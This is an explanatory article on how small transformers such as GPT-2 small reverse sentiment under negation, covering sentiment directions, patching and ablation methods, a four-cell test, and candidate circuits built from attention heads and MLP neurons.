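# How small transformers reverse sentiment under negation: evidence from traced circuits

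## Background: sentiment directions and how components are traced

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a word or passage expresses. A negator, such as "not", "never" or "don't", can reverse it. For example, "fail" is negative, but "You never fail" is praise. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and it will often predict badly if it does not account for this reversal. Research on how models detect the reversal is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through the computations of its parts.

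Current work on this subject began with *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which reported that in several models a single direction in the internal activations mostly captures sentiment, with positive words towards one end and negative words towards the other. A revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), added more models. Both versions also describe a circuit of nine attention heads that completes simple movie reviews in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. These reviews contain no negators, so the circuit does not by itself explain negation. In a separate experiment on the same model, both versions report that activations along the sentiment direction change sign at negated words.

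### The residual stream, attention heads and MLPs

GPT-2 small is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of several hundred numbers at each token's position. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the text. It then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, followed by a small feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each head and MLP adds its output to the vector. This running vector is the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. At one position, after layer L:

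x = e + (sum of all head outputs up to L) + (sum of all MLP outputs up to L)

The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays there until a later component cancels it by adding its opposite.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. For each receiving position, it computes weights over the available positions, called the attention pattern, based on how well the receiving position's "query" vector matches each source's "key" vector. It then uses these weights to average the sources' "value" vectors, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream at the receiving position. An MLP works at one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream at that position, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result. Heads are the only components that carry information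 across positions, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small picks out names. An MLP can therefore respond to an earlier word only after a head has brought information about it.

In GPT-2, as in every other decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "You never fail", the vector at "fail" can therefore include information from "never". In "Was it good? Not at all", the vector at "good" does not depend on the words that follow, so only later positions can represent the negation.

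Suppose d is a vector of length one that points from negative towards positive words: the sentiment direction. The sentiment activation of a token at a given layer is the dot product of the residual stream with it:

s = x · d

Since x is a sum, s is too, and each head or MLP contributes the dot product of its output with d. A larger s means a more positive reading, but neutral words don't necessarily score zero. In the revised paper's plot for the Pythia-2.8b model, the activations for ordinary web text are all below zero, with neutral words in the middle of the range.

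### How researchers trace components

Most of the evidence on sentiment circuits comes from one template, which Tigges and colleagues call ToyMovieReview: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive ("perfect", "enjoyed") or both negative ("terrible", "hated"), and the model supplies the next word.

To score the answer, they use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. With n positive and n negative candidates:

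logit difference = (1/n) × sum over i of [logit(positive word i) − logit(negative word i)]

The lists in the 2023 version have five words each, including "great" and "amazing" on one side and "terrible" and "awful" on the other. Wang and colleagues had used the same measure for a choice between two names. The measure is useful because logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, so a component that adds a given vector to the stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Probabilities don't have this property. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a gain of 2 in one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They also warn that an intervention that merely damages the model will usually lower the score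 of its preferred answer, which can be mistaken for a shift towards the other answer.

The basic intervention is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the "perfect" review and saves its activations, then runs it on the "terrible" review and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If patching the vector at the adjective makes "great" more likely, that vector carries information the answer depends on. Copying an activation from the prompt that shows the behaviour into the one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results, for instance when a backup head takes over from a disabled one.

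Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection. Suppose an early head writes to the position of the second "movie" and a later head reads from there. The researcher changes the early head's output only in the input to the later head and holds all other heads at their original values. In the version Wang and colleagues introduced, the MLPs in between can change, so a "direct" path between two heads may run through an MLP.

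Directional patching changes an activation along one direction only. If x is the vector at "terrible" and y the vector at "perfect" in the matched review, the patched vector is

x − (x · d)d + (y · d)d

which has the sentiment activation of "perfect" and is otherwise still the vector for "terrible".

Ablation removes a component's contribution and does not require a matched prompt. The researcher replaces a head's output at "movie" with zeros, or with its average over many reviews, and measures how far the logit difference falls. Zero is an arbitrary value that later components may not handle well, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they used averages. Directional ablation replaces only the part of the output that lies along d.

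Direct attribution splits a quantity into the parts that each component added, using a single run of the unmodified model. For example, it can measure how much each head and MLP contributed to the logit difference between "great" and "terrible" at the final "is" of a review. The same method works for a sentiment activation or the input to a single neuron.

Direct attribution only decomposes a sum, and reading a sentiment activation is likewise an observation. The other four methods are interventions and can support causal claims, but only about the prompts tested. Patching between "perfect" and "terrible" finds components that handle this difference and misses any that treat the two reviews alike. The choice of metric and of the altered prompt can also change which interpretation the results favour, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language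 Models*.

### Fitting the sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues fitted the sentiment direction d from the residual stream at the adjective in ToyMovieReview prompts. They had 85 adjectives and set 30 aside for testing. The word lists in the 2023 version contain 31 positive and 24 negative training adjectives, although the count in its text is 30 of each. The dataset is tiny by either count, and none of its prompts contains a negator.

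Three of their fitting methods matter here. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels, and the direction is the line from one cluster's centre to the other's. Logistic regression uses the labels to fit a weight vector w so that 1/(1 + exp(−w · x)) predicts whether an adjective is positive, and the direction is w scaled to length one. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, pairs positive with negative prompts and applies directional patching along a trial direction. It then adjusts that direction by gradient descent until the patches move the logit difference as far as possible towards the sentiment of the prompt they came from.

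Tigges and colleagues describe the resulting directions as noisy approximations of the same one. Agreement is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space with this many dimensions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, k-means and DAS agree at 0.73 (an angle of about 43 degrees), k-means and logistic regression at 0.79, and logistic regression and DAS at 0.87. A random direction scores 0.02 or less against all three. Agreement is higher in Pythia-2.8b (0.82 to 0.95) and much lower in two of the models added in the revision, Gemma-2B (0.46 to 0.55) and StableLM-3B (0.30 to 0.69). The phrase "one direction" therefore describes GPT-2 small and Pythia fairly well, but is only loosely accurate for the others.

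The researchers tested in two ways whether the direction picks up sentiment beyond the template. First, they took the 0.1% of web-text tokens with the highest and lowest activations and had GPT-4 label them. In GPT-2 small, the direction matched the labels for 78% to 91% of these tokens, depending on the fitting method and the version of the paper. Second, they used k-means clusters from GPT-2 small to sort held-out words. The clusters sorted adjectives perfectly up to layer 9 and verbs perfectly from layer 1 to layer 11. On adverbs, in sentences about a traveller's mood, accuracy rose from 50% at the embedding to 84% at layer 6, then fell. By the final layer, the clusters failed even on adjectives.

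### Evidence that the direction affects the output

A direction can correlate with sentiment even if the model doesn't use it. Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia-1.4b uses a sentiment direction by applying directional patching, first to movie reviews with held-out adjectives and then to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from real film reviews with every phrase labelled by people. They kept only the Treebank phrases that the model already classified correctly, which removed 17%, and matched them by length into 460 pairs. The table shows the share of cases in which the logit difference changed sign, and its mean change, where 100% means that the sign reversed and the size stayed the same.

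| Direction | Sign flips, toy reviews | Sign flips, Treebank | Mean change, toy reviews | Mean change, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 67.2% | 22.1% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The gap between the fitted directions and the random one is too wide to be an accident. DAS learned its direction from a few dozen adjectives in a single template, yet changing one number along that direction at one layer reverses the model's sentiment prediction on more than half of real phrases. These figures may overstate the effect, because each is for the best layer, chosen after the fact. DAS is also trained to produce the kind of change that the test measures, and Tigges and colleagues name overfitting as a danger. When they let DAS use three dimensions instead of one,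 its flip rate on the Treebank dropped to 39.4%. K-means and logistic regression are not trained this way, and they change the sign on only about one in six real phrases.

Ablation supports the same conclusion in a larger model. On Treebank sentences that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and that contained at least one comma, removing the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% (chance is 50%). Removing random directions lowered it by less than 1%. Later work found similar results in newer models. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing an axis that runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions lowered sentiment accuracy in Qwen3-8B by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), pushing activations along a direction fitted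 to sentiment labels consistently moved sentiment predictions more than pushing them along emotion directions did. The sentiment and emotion directions overlap substantially, so a sentiment direction may also carry some emotional content.

For GPT-2 small, the Treebank test used a different ending, "Overall the movie was very", and compared "good" with "bad". As in the Pythia models, the fitted directions tended to work best near the middle layers. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is more than a feature of the word embeddings. They also added multiples of the direction to the first layer of GPT-2 small while it continued a glowing review. Larger additions in the negative direction made the continuations more negative, and the text stayed largely coherent. They tried this on only one prompt and were wary of forcing activations outside their normal range. Still,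 the text changed smoothly, which gave them some confidence in the result.

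## What counts as reversing sentiment

Adding the sentiment direction to the residual stream changes the tone of what GPT-2 small writes, but this does not show what happens to a word's sentiment when a negator comes before it. "Not" could change a sentiment score in at least three ways. Let s be the score of a word, above zero for positive words and below zero for negative ones, and let s′ be its score after negation:

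- Penalty: s′ = s − p. Every word loses the same amount, whatever its sentiment.
- Shift: s′ = s − sign(s) × c. The word moves a fixed distance towards the opposite pole.
- Full reversal: s′ = −s. The word keeps its strength and changes its sign.

Here, "reversal" without "full" means any change of sign. A shift large enough to move a word's sentiment past zero therefore also counts as a reversal.

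### Why "not terrible" is not "great"

Developers of sentiment analysers had to choose between these rules long before anyone looked inside language models. *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes SO-CAL, a program that scores text with a hand-made dictionary running from −5 to +5. Full reversal gives implausible results at the ends of this scale. "Excellent" scores +5, so "not excellent" would score −5, the same as "atrocious" and worse than "not good" at −3. By the same rule, "not terrible" would score as high as "excellent".

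SO-CAL instead shifts the score of each negated word by 4 points. "Not terrible" then scores −1 and "not terrific" +1, which suits the lukewarm opinions these phrases usually express. Milder words still change sign, such as "bad", which goes from −3 to +1. The rule also produces odd results. "Not acceptable" scores −3, well below "not good" at −1, because "acceptable" starts at only +1.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, compared the two rules with human ratings. They took 2,261 pairs of a negator and a phrase from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has ratings from 0 to 1 for both the phrase and its negated form. On 416 test pairs, predictions from full reversal differed from the human rating by 0.148 on average and those from a fixed shift by 0.145, compared with 0.280 for random guesses. Using separate shifts for each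 negator, and for positive and negative phrases, reduced the error to 0.139. A neural network that also used the words of the phrase reduced it to 0.110, an improvement much larger than the difference between the two rules.

*The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) gives words and phrases sentiment scores from −1 to 1, based on people's choices of the most positive and most negative item in sets of four. Negators lowered the scores of positive words by 0.926 on average and raised those of negative words by 0.791. Strong words moved further than weak ones, so the shift was not a fixed amount, but they did not move far enough for full reversal. The same negator also had very different effects on similarly positive words. "Easy", "good" and "better" all score between 0.48 and 0.60, yet "never easy" scores −0.112, "never good"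 −0.542 and "never better" +0.666. "Never better" is presumably positive because people read it as "has never been better".

A model that gives "not terrible" a slightly negative score may agree with human readers, so a test of negation should not require an equal and opposite score.

### The four-cell test

The simplest adequate test uses one positive and one negative word, each with and without "not". Suppose that "good" scores +2 and "bad" scores −2. The interaction measures how differently "not" affects the two words:

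interaction = [s(not good) − s(good)] − [s(not bad) − s(bad)]

| Effect of "not" | s(not good) | s(not bad) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | (−1.5) − (−1.5) = 0 |
| Shift of 3 | −1 | +1 | (−3) − (+3) = −6 |
| Full reversal | −2 | +2 | (−4) − (+4) = −8 |

An experiment must negate both positive and negative words to distinguish a model that reverses sentiment from one that merely treats "not" as a bad sign. With a penalty of 4 instead of 1.5, "not good" would score −2, as it does under full reversal. With a penalty of 3, it would score −1, as it does under the shift. The difference appears only with "not bad", which scores −6 under the penalty of 4 and +2 under full reversal.

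A negative interaction is not enough on its own either. The same quantity can be written as

interaction = [s(not good) − s(not bad)] − [s(good) − s(bad)]

The gap between the plain words is 4. If "not" gave both negated phrases the same score, the interaction would be −4. "Not bad" scores higher than "not good" only if the interaction is below −4. In general, negation swaps the order of the two words only if the interaction is negative and larger in size than the gap.

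Anything that "not" adds equally to both phrases also cancels out of the interaction. If "not" fully reverses sentiment and also subtracts 3, "not good" scores −5 and "not bad" scores −1. The interaction is still −8, even though "not bad" remains negative, so researchers should report all four scores. The same cancellation helps with sentiment activations, where neutral words may not score zero, because moving the zero point changes which words appear to flip but doesn't change the interaction.

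People's judgements of negated adjectives fit a shift in meaning better than a full reversal. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) had 78 participants rate phrases such as "really not good" on a scale between two opposites, using six pairs of adjectives that included bad and good, and slow and fast. The interaction between adjective and negation was very large. Negated adjectives moved towards the opposite meaning but stopped short of it, so "not good" was not as bad as "bad". A second group of 55, who received no feedback on their ratings, gave the same result.

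Participants gave their ratings with a mouse. After a negated adjective, the cursor first moved towards the adjective's meaning without the negation, and turned towards the opposite meaning only from about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. Brain recordings from 26 other people were consistent with this. For roughly the first half-second, activity patterns that distinguished "good" from "bad" in affirmative phrases also distinguished them in negated ones. A measurement taken at the adjective can therefore differ from the final interpretation, and the same may be true of a language model.

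### Early tests on the Sentiment Treebank

In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, which introduced the Treebank, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) tested negation by writing negated versions of 21 positive and 21 negative sentences. For example, "The story is stupid and obvious" became "The story is not stupid or obvious".

They held the two halves to different standards. A negated positive sentence had to come out negative, but a negated negative sentence only had to become less negative. They reasoned that a "not terrible" film need not be good. Their best model, a recursive network that builds its prediction phrase by phrase along a parse tree, met the standard on 71.4% of the positive sentences and 81.8% of the negative ones. (The second figure cannot come from exactly 21 sentences, since 17 out of 21 is 81.0%.) The percentages are not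 comparable, because the first measures reversals and the second measures any increase in score. But the result on negative sentences is evidence against a pure penalty, which can never raise a score.

Some of the sentence pairs don't meet the requirements of the four-cell test because the negated version contains no negator. For example, "one of the most compelling variations" becomes "one of the least compelling", and "a pretty amazing accomplishment" becomes "a failed accomplishment". A model could get such pairs right by recognising a word like "failed" as negative, without handling negation.

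### A classifier that learned a penalty

Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, give an example of a model that passes on positive words and fails on negative ones. They analysed mathematically what several simple networks learn when they train on labelled text. For a classifier with a single self-attention layer and no MLP, they predicted that each token would acquire a score according to how often it occurs in positive and negative examples. The score of a whole text is then a weighted sum of its token scores:

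s(text) = sum over i and j of a(i, j) × s(token j)

Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The weights are positive and add up to 1 for each i. If the two positions in "not bad" attend equally to both tokens, the formula reduces to

s(not bad) = s(not) + s(bad)

The token "not" lowers the phrase's score whenever s(not) is negative. Uneven attention changes how much each token counts, but it cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one, so two tokens with negative scores always make a negative phrase.

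To test this, the researchers trained a small classifier, with vectors of 64 numbers, on 98,794 sentences and phrases from the Treebank, many of them negated. They then took positive and negative adjectives and compared their scores with and without "not" in front. Adding "not" lowered the scores of positive adjectives, as it should, but it also lowered the scores of negative ones, making them more negative. This happened because "not" occurred 2,086 times in negative training examples and only 813 times in positive ones, so it had acquired a negative score of its own.

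Sun and colleagues report similar patterns for a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in a sliding window, and for a Transformer. But a model that multiplies the vectors of adjacent words did raise the scores of negated negative adjectives. The Treebank labels therefore contained enough information to learn the correct behaviour, but the additive models did not learn it.

The failure of these small classifiers, which were trained from scratch, does not imply that GPT-2 small fails too. GPT-2 small has MLPs between its attention steps, so the simple sum above does not describe it, and its heads and MLPs could compute a reversal in several ways. The experiment does show that confusing a penalty with a reversal is a practical risk. Someone who tested the self-attention classifier only on phrases like "not good" would have concluded that it handled negation well.

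### Hard cases

The right answer is not always clear, even with the four-cell test. "Not bad" can mean "tolerable" or, as an understatement, "very good". A modest positive score, such as SO-CAL's +1, is a reasonable target. "Terrible" starts further from zero than "bad", so it may stay negative when negated. A model that applies a shift can therefore flip "bad" but not "terrible", which looks inconsistent if one only counts sign changes.

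In "You never fail", "fail" is an ordinary negative word, and "never" should make it positive. In "The film never fails to entertain", "fails" also negates "entertain". *Towards Bootstrapping a Polarity Shifter Lexicon* (2017) classes "fail" as a polarity shifter, a content word that works much like a negator, so "failed to pass" means "did not pass". "Never" and "fails" cancel out, leaving the sentence as positive as "entertain", but "The film never fails to disappoint" is a complaint. GPT-2 small has the same vector at "fails" in both film sentences because the words that distinguish them come later, so no single sentiment activation at "fails" can be right for both.

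The three rules also differ on double negation. Two full reversals take "good" from +2 to −2 and back to +2. Two penalties of 1.5 take it to −1, because the second "not" lowers the score again. Two shifts of 3 take "good" to −1 and back to +2, but they take a word at +5 to +2 and then to −1, because the score is still positive after the first shift. A fixed shift therefore cannot fully explain how negation affects strong words. People also seem to treat double negation differently from other negation. In the version of the rating experiment without feedback, Zuanazzi and colleagues found that mouse movements for "not not" phrases differed from those for other negated phrases, and they left the "not not" phrases out of the timing analysis.

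Natural sentences often contain several negators without containing a double negation. *SentiBERT* (Yin, Meng and Chang, 2020) grouped Treebank sentences by their number of negation words, up to six. Its model, which combines a pretrained transformer with a parse tree, had its largest lead over other models on the sentences with the most negation words. This result is little evidence about cancellation, because the count alone does not show whether one negator applies to another or each applies to a different phrase.

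In "The film is not only good but also short", "not" applies to "only" and the film is still good, so the sentiment should not reverse. If the score of "good" flips here, the model is responding to the presence of "not" rather than to what it negates, which makes the phrase a useful control. The phrase "no doubt a winner", from a positive Treebank sentence that Socher and colleagues used, is praise even though "no" is a negator and "doubt" is a negative word. Conversely, a negator can affect a word that is not next to it. Taboada and colleagues give the example "Nobody gives a good performance in this movie", in which two words separate "nobody" from "good".

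A negator can also follow the sentiment word. In another of their examples, the writer had expected a film to be as good as an earlier one, "but unfortunately, it wasn't". SO-CAL searches only backwards for negators, so it cannot connect "wasn't" with "good". It also skips "good" because the word follows "would", which marks the statement as hypothetical. A decoder-only model has a related limit, since its vector at "good" cannot depend on the later "wasn't". When Tigges and colleagues ran 27 negated prompts through GPT-2 small, they measured the sentiment activation at the negated word, which can only show the effect of earlier negators. For later negators, the four scores have to come from a later token or from the logit difference.

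## How attention heads and MLPs could reverse a sign

In "The film was not good", GPT-2 small can first combine the negator with the adjective at the position of "good". A head must bring information from "not" to that position, and some component must then change the sign of the sentiment activation. The arithmetic of heads and MLPs shows which components could do this.

### The limit of a single head

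Suppose that a head at the adjective attends to "not" with weight a. The head multiplies the vector at "not" by a fixed matrix W, which combines its value and output weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. The sentiment activation of the adjective then changes by

a × c, where c = (W x_not) · d

The vector at "not" cannot depend on later words, so at every layer c is the same whether "good" or "bad" follows. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about one-layer models, where positions that attend equally to a source token receive the same effect from it.

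If a is 0.5 and c is −3, "good" falls from +2 to +0.5 and "bad" falls from −2 to −3.5. Both words fall by 1.5, which is the penalty in the four-cell test, and the interaction is zero. Adding more heads of this kind only adds more constants. Changing the sign of c doesn't help either, because the head would then raise both words.

The same limit causes errors in trained models. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one attention layer and no MLPs. If a single head in such a model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head's effect is the product of its attention weight, which depends on the source token and the receiving token, and a second factor, which depends on the source token and the predicted word. In negation, the source is "not" and the receiving token is the adjective. Attention weights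 are never negative, so the adjective can change the size of the effect but not its direction.

A head that also reads the adjective can do slightly more. Its attention weights sum to 1, so attending to "not" leaves less attention for other tokens. Suppose a head normally attends to the adjective from the adjective's own position and strengthens its sentiment, from +2 to +3 for a positive word and from −2 to −3 for a negative one. If all of that attention moves to "not", and "not" adds nothing along the sentiment direction, the words return to +2 and −2. They have moved in opposite directions, as a shift requires, but the head can only remove its own contribution, so the word's original sentiment remains in the stream and keeps its sign.

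### Heads whose attention depends on sentiment

The penalty result assumes that "good" and "bad" attend equally to "not". In a real head, the query comes from the adjective, so attention can differ between them. For example, a head might add −4 along the sentiment direction at full attention, and attend to "not" with weight 0.75 from positive words and 0 from negative ones. Negation then correctly turns "good" from +2 to −1, but leaves "bad" at −2. The interaction is −3, which is too small to swap the order of two words that start 4 apart.

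A second head can reverse the sign of negative words. It attends to "not" only from those words, again with weight 0.75, and would add +4 at full attention, so it adds +3. Together, the two heads move "good" from +2 to −1 and "bad" from −2 to +1.

*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that an attention head can exactly reproduce an MLP neuron for some activation functions. One of these is SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. In the paper's construction, the attention weight supplies that number and the value vector supplies x. The proof also covers an approximation of GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, that differs from GELU by at most about 0.02.

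So attention can, in principle, do more than apply penalties. But the construction needs one head per neuron, an extra "bias" token, and an unusual rule that lets each token attend only to itself and the bias token. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer and thousands of neurons in each MLP, so neurons are the more practical place to combine two facts about a word.

### Two neurons are enough

A head whose output is the same for "good" and "bad" can't reverse sentiment by itself, but an MLP at the adjective can use that output as a mark that the word is negated. The mark doesn't have to carry sentiment, and it can lie in a different direction from d.

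Let v be the word's sentiment, either +1 or −1, and let n be 1 if the word carries the mark and 0 if it does not. ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Two neurons then suffice:

- Neuron A computes ReLU(n − v − 1) and adds 2 times the result along the sentiment direction.
- Neuron B computes ReLU(n + v − 1) and subtracts 2 times the result.

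| Phrase | v | n | Input to A | Input to B | Amount added | New sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| not good | +1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| not bad | −1 | 1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Neuron A is active only for negated negative words, and neuron B only for negated positive words. A single ReLU neuron could not do both jobs because its output is never negative, so it can push in only one direction. The design uses a standard way to compute a logical AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula: ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 if x and y are both 1, and 0 if either is 0.

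GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is slightly negative for negative inputs, but this makes little difference. Because GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, the two neurons still add exactly −2 to "not good" and +2 to "not bad". In the plain cases, they shrink the sentiment from ±1 to about ±0.91.

Words of different strengths are a bigger problem for the idealised circuit. If "excellent" has v = 2.5, neuron B is active even without a negator, since 0 + 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. It subtracts 3 and makes plain "excellent" negative. The remedy is a stronger mark and a higher threshold:

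A = ReLU(Kn − v − K), B = ReLU(Kn + v − K)

Here K is at least as large as the strongest sentiment. Without the mark, both neurons output zero. With the mark, K cancels and the neurons compute ReLU(−v) and ReLU(v). If their output weights are +w and −w, the new sentiment is (1 − w)v. A w of 2 fully reverses the sentiment, a w of 1.5 gives the opposite sentiment at half strength, and a w below 1 only weakens the original sentiment. Values of w between 1 and 2 fit the pattern that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found in human ratings.

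### Why a real model may not have two such neurons

Hänni and colleagues show that a network can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron detects whether at least two features from a random subset are active. A later component determines whether two particular features are both active by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. The errors stay small as long as few features are active at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes small trained networks that also share neurons between features, although their solutions depend on the architecture and the training objective.

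GPT-2 small could therefore spread its processing of negation over many neurons that also do other work. Ablating any one of them might have little effect, even if the MLP as a whole were essential. Tigges and colleagues did find single neurons with interpretable triggers. L5N671 activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't", which is close to the condition for neuron A. L3N1605 activates on "hesitate" after a negation.

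*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) describes a trained MLP that combines negation and sentiment in this way. The MLP is part of a 6-layer model with about 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The model's MLPs are bilinear, meaning they multiply pairs of weighted sums of their input instead of applying ReLU or GELU.

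The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Two of the features it found in the output of one MLP have almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both activate on negators such as "not" and "wasn't", but one makes positive next words like "good" and "safe" more likely, while the other does the same for negative words like "hurt" and "sad".

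For the feature that favours positive words, the MLP's weights form something close to an AND. Inputs that favour negative next words interact strongly with inputs that signal a negator, but neither kind has much effect alone. Two terms dominate the calculation, and they have nearly equal and opposite weights, 0.62 and −0.66. A simplified version shows why this works. If one term measures the sum of a sentiment signal s and a negation signal n, and the other measures their difference, then

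(s + n)² − (s − n)² = 4sn

The result is zero unless both signals are present, and it changes sign with s. The two terms alone have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature is active.

Pearce and colleagues' circuit is good evidence that training can produce a multiplicative negation circuit in an MLP. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 small, for three reasons. GPT-2 small uses GELU, which works differently from multiplication. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example. Their circuit also acts at the negator and changes the prediction of the next word, whereas a reversal at "good" in "not good" changes the representation of a word the model has already read.

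### Suppression and construction

A model can also give the right answer without changing the sentiment of the negated word. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, distinguish two hypotheses for prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In the construction hypothesis, it first forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of answers such as "mammal". They argue that adding up each word's separate effect on the scores cannot be enough, because "not" can apply to any concept and so doesn't favor any particular answer by itself.

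For sentiment, suppression can take a weaker or a stronger form. In the weaker form, later heads stop reading the negated word, which removes its influence but does not reverse it. If "good" and "bad" were the only evidence and scored +2 and −2, both would score 0 after "not". In the stronger form, the one Zhou and colleagues mean, a component reads the word and lowers the scores of related outputs. Wang and colleagues had found heads in GPT-2 small that do this for names.

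Strong suppression can reverse the sign of the logit difference. Suppose the logit for "terrible" is 2 higher than the logit for "great" after "bad". Lowering "terrible" by 3 puts "great" ahead by 1, and so does raising "great" by 3. Because the logit difference is the same in both cases, researchers cannot use it alone to tell whether the model suppressed the negative answer or promoted the positive one. They have to compare each set of logits separately with the logits of neutral words.

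The two-neuron circuit is a very simple form of construction because it computes a new sentiment value for the whole phrase. A richer form could give "not bad" a meaning such as "tolerable" along other directions and leave the old negative activation in place. Zhou and colleagues found suppression and construction together in two larger models.

### Antonym heads

Some attention heads, called antonym heads, turn words into their opposites. One can see what a head would write if it attended to a given word by multiplying an early vector for the word by the head's value and output weights, and then by the matrix that produces the logits. On a list of 54 pairs of opposites, head 9.1 in Pythia-1b gives the highest score to the listed opposite for slightly more than 60% of the words. Some of its errors are reasonable, such as "soft" instead of "quiet" for "loud". Of 13 models with 70 million to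 3 billion parameters, 11 appear to contain an antonym head, though this count relies on visual inspection of the scores.

The largest eigenvalues of these heads' weights are mostly close to −1, which means that the heads reverse the sign of certain directions but keep their length about the same. These directions plausibly include the ones that distinguish opposites, but attempts to confirm this by manipulating those directions were inconclusive. In two of four models, ablating the top-scoring head damaged the prediction of opposites more than ablating any other head. That test used a list of pairs such as "hot cold" as the prompt, without negators.

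Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, measured this kind of mapping for 20 relations in six models. A head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs in which the second word is among the head's top outputs for the first. They computed the score from the weights alone, then again from the head's output on prompts like "This is a document about hot". For antonyms in Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores had a correlation of 0.86 across heads, or 0.90 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself.

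The weights therefore predict well what an antonym head writes about a word, but these prompts contain no negators either. The method also leaves out the query and key weights, which determine when the head attends to the word. This omission matters for negation. Suppose that a head reads the adjective at its own position with weight a and adds −k times its sentiment. The new sentiment is

s′ = s(1 − ak)

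If a and k are the same with and without "not", the head has the same effect on "good" and "not good". It makes plain "good" negative if ak is above 1 and erases the word's sentiment if ak equals 1. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads with large negative eigenvalues, which attend mainly to the current token, may delete information in this way.

An antonym head implements negation only if a negator switches it on. With k = 2, attention of 0.05 without a negator and 0.9 with one would give "good" a value of +1.8, "not good" −1.6, "bad" −1.8 and "not bad" +1.6. An earlier head could switch on the antonym head by marking "good" as negated, which would change the antonym head's query or key, and so its attention. These effects, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition and K-composition, give a later head much more complex attention patterns than it could have alone. The same mechanism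 could instead make a later head stop attending to a negated word.

### Word order as a test

In "not good", any of these mechanisms can act at "good" or later. In "Good? Not at all", the model must reverse the sign at "Not" or later, for example by bringing the sentiment of "Good" and the negation to one later position, where an MLP can combine them.

Word order also affects what a single head can move from the negation word. In "not good", the vector at "not" contains nothing about the adjective, which comes later. In "Good? Not at all", a head in an earlier layer may already have copied the sentiment of "Good" to "Not", and an MLP there can reverse it. A head in a later layer that attends to "Not" can then move different content depending on whether the first word was "Good" or "Bad", even if it attends to "Not" equally in both cases.

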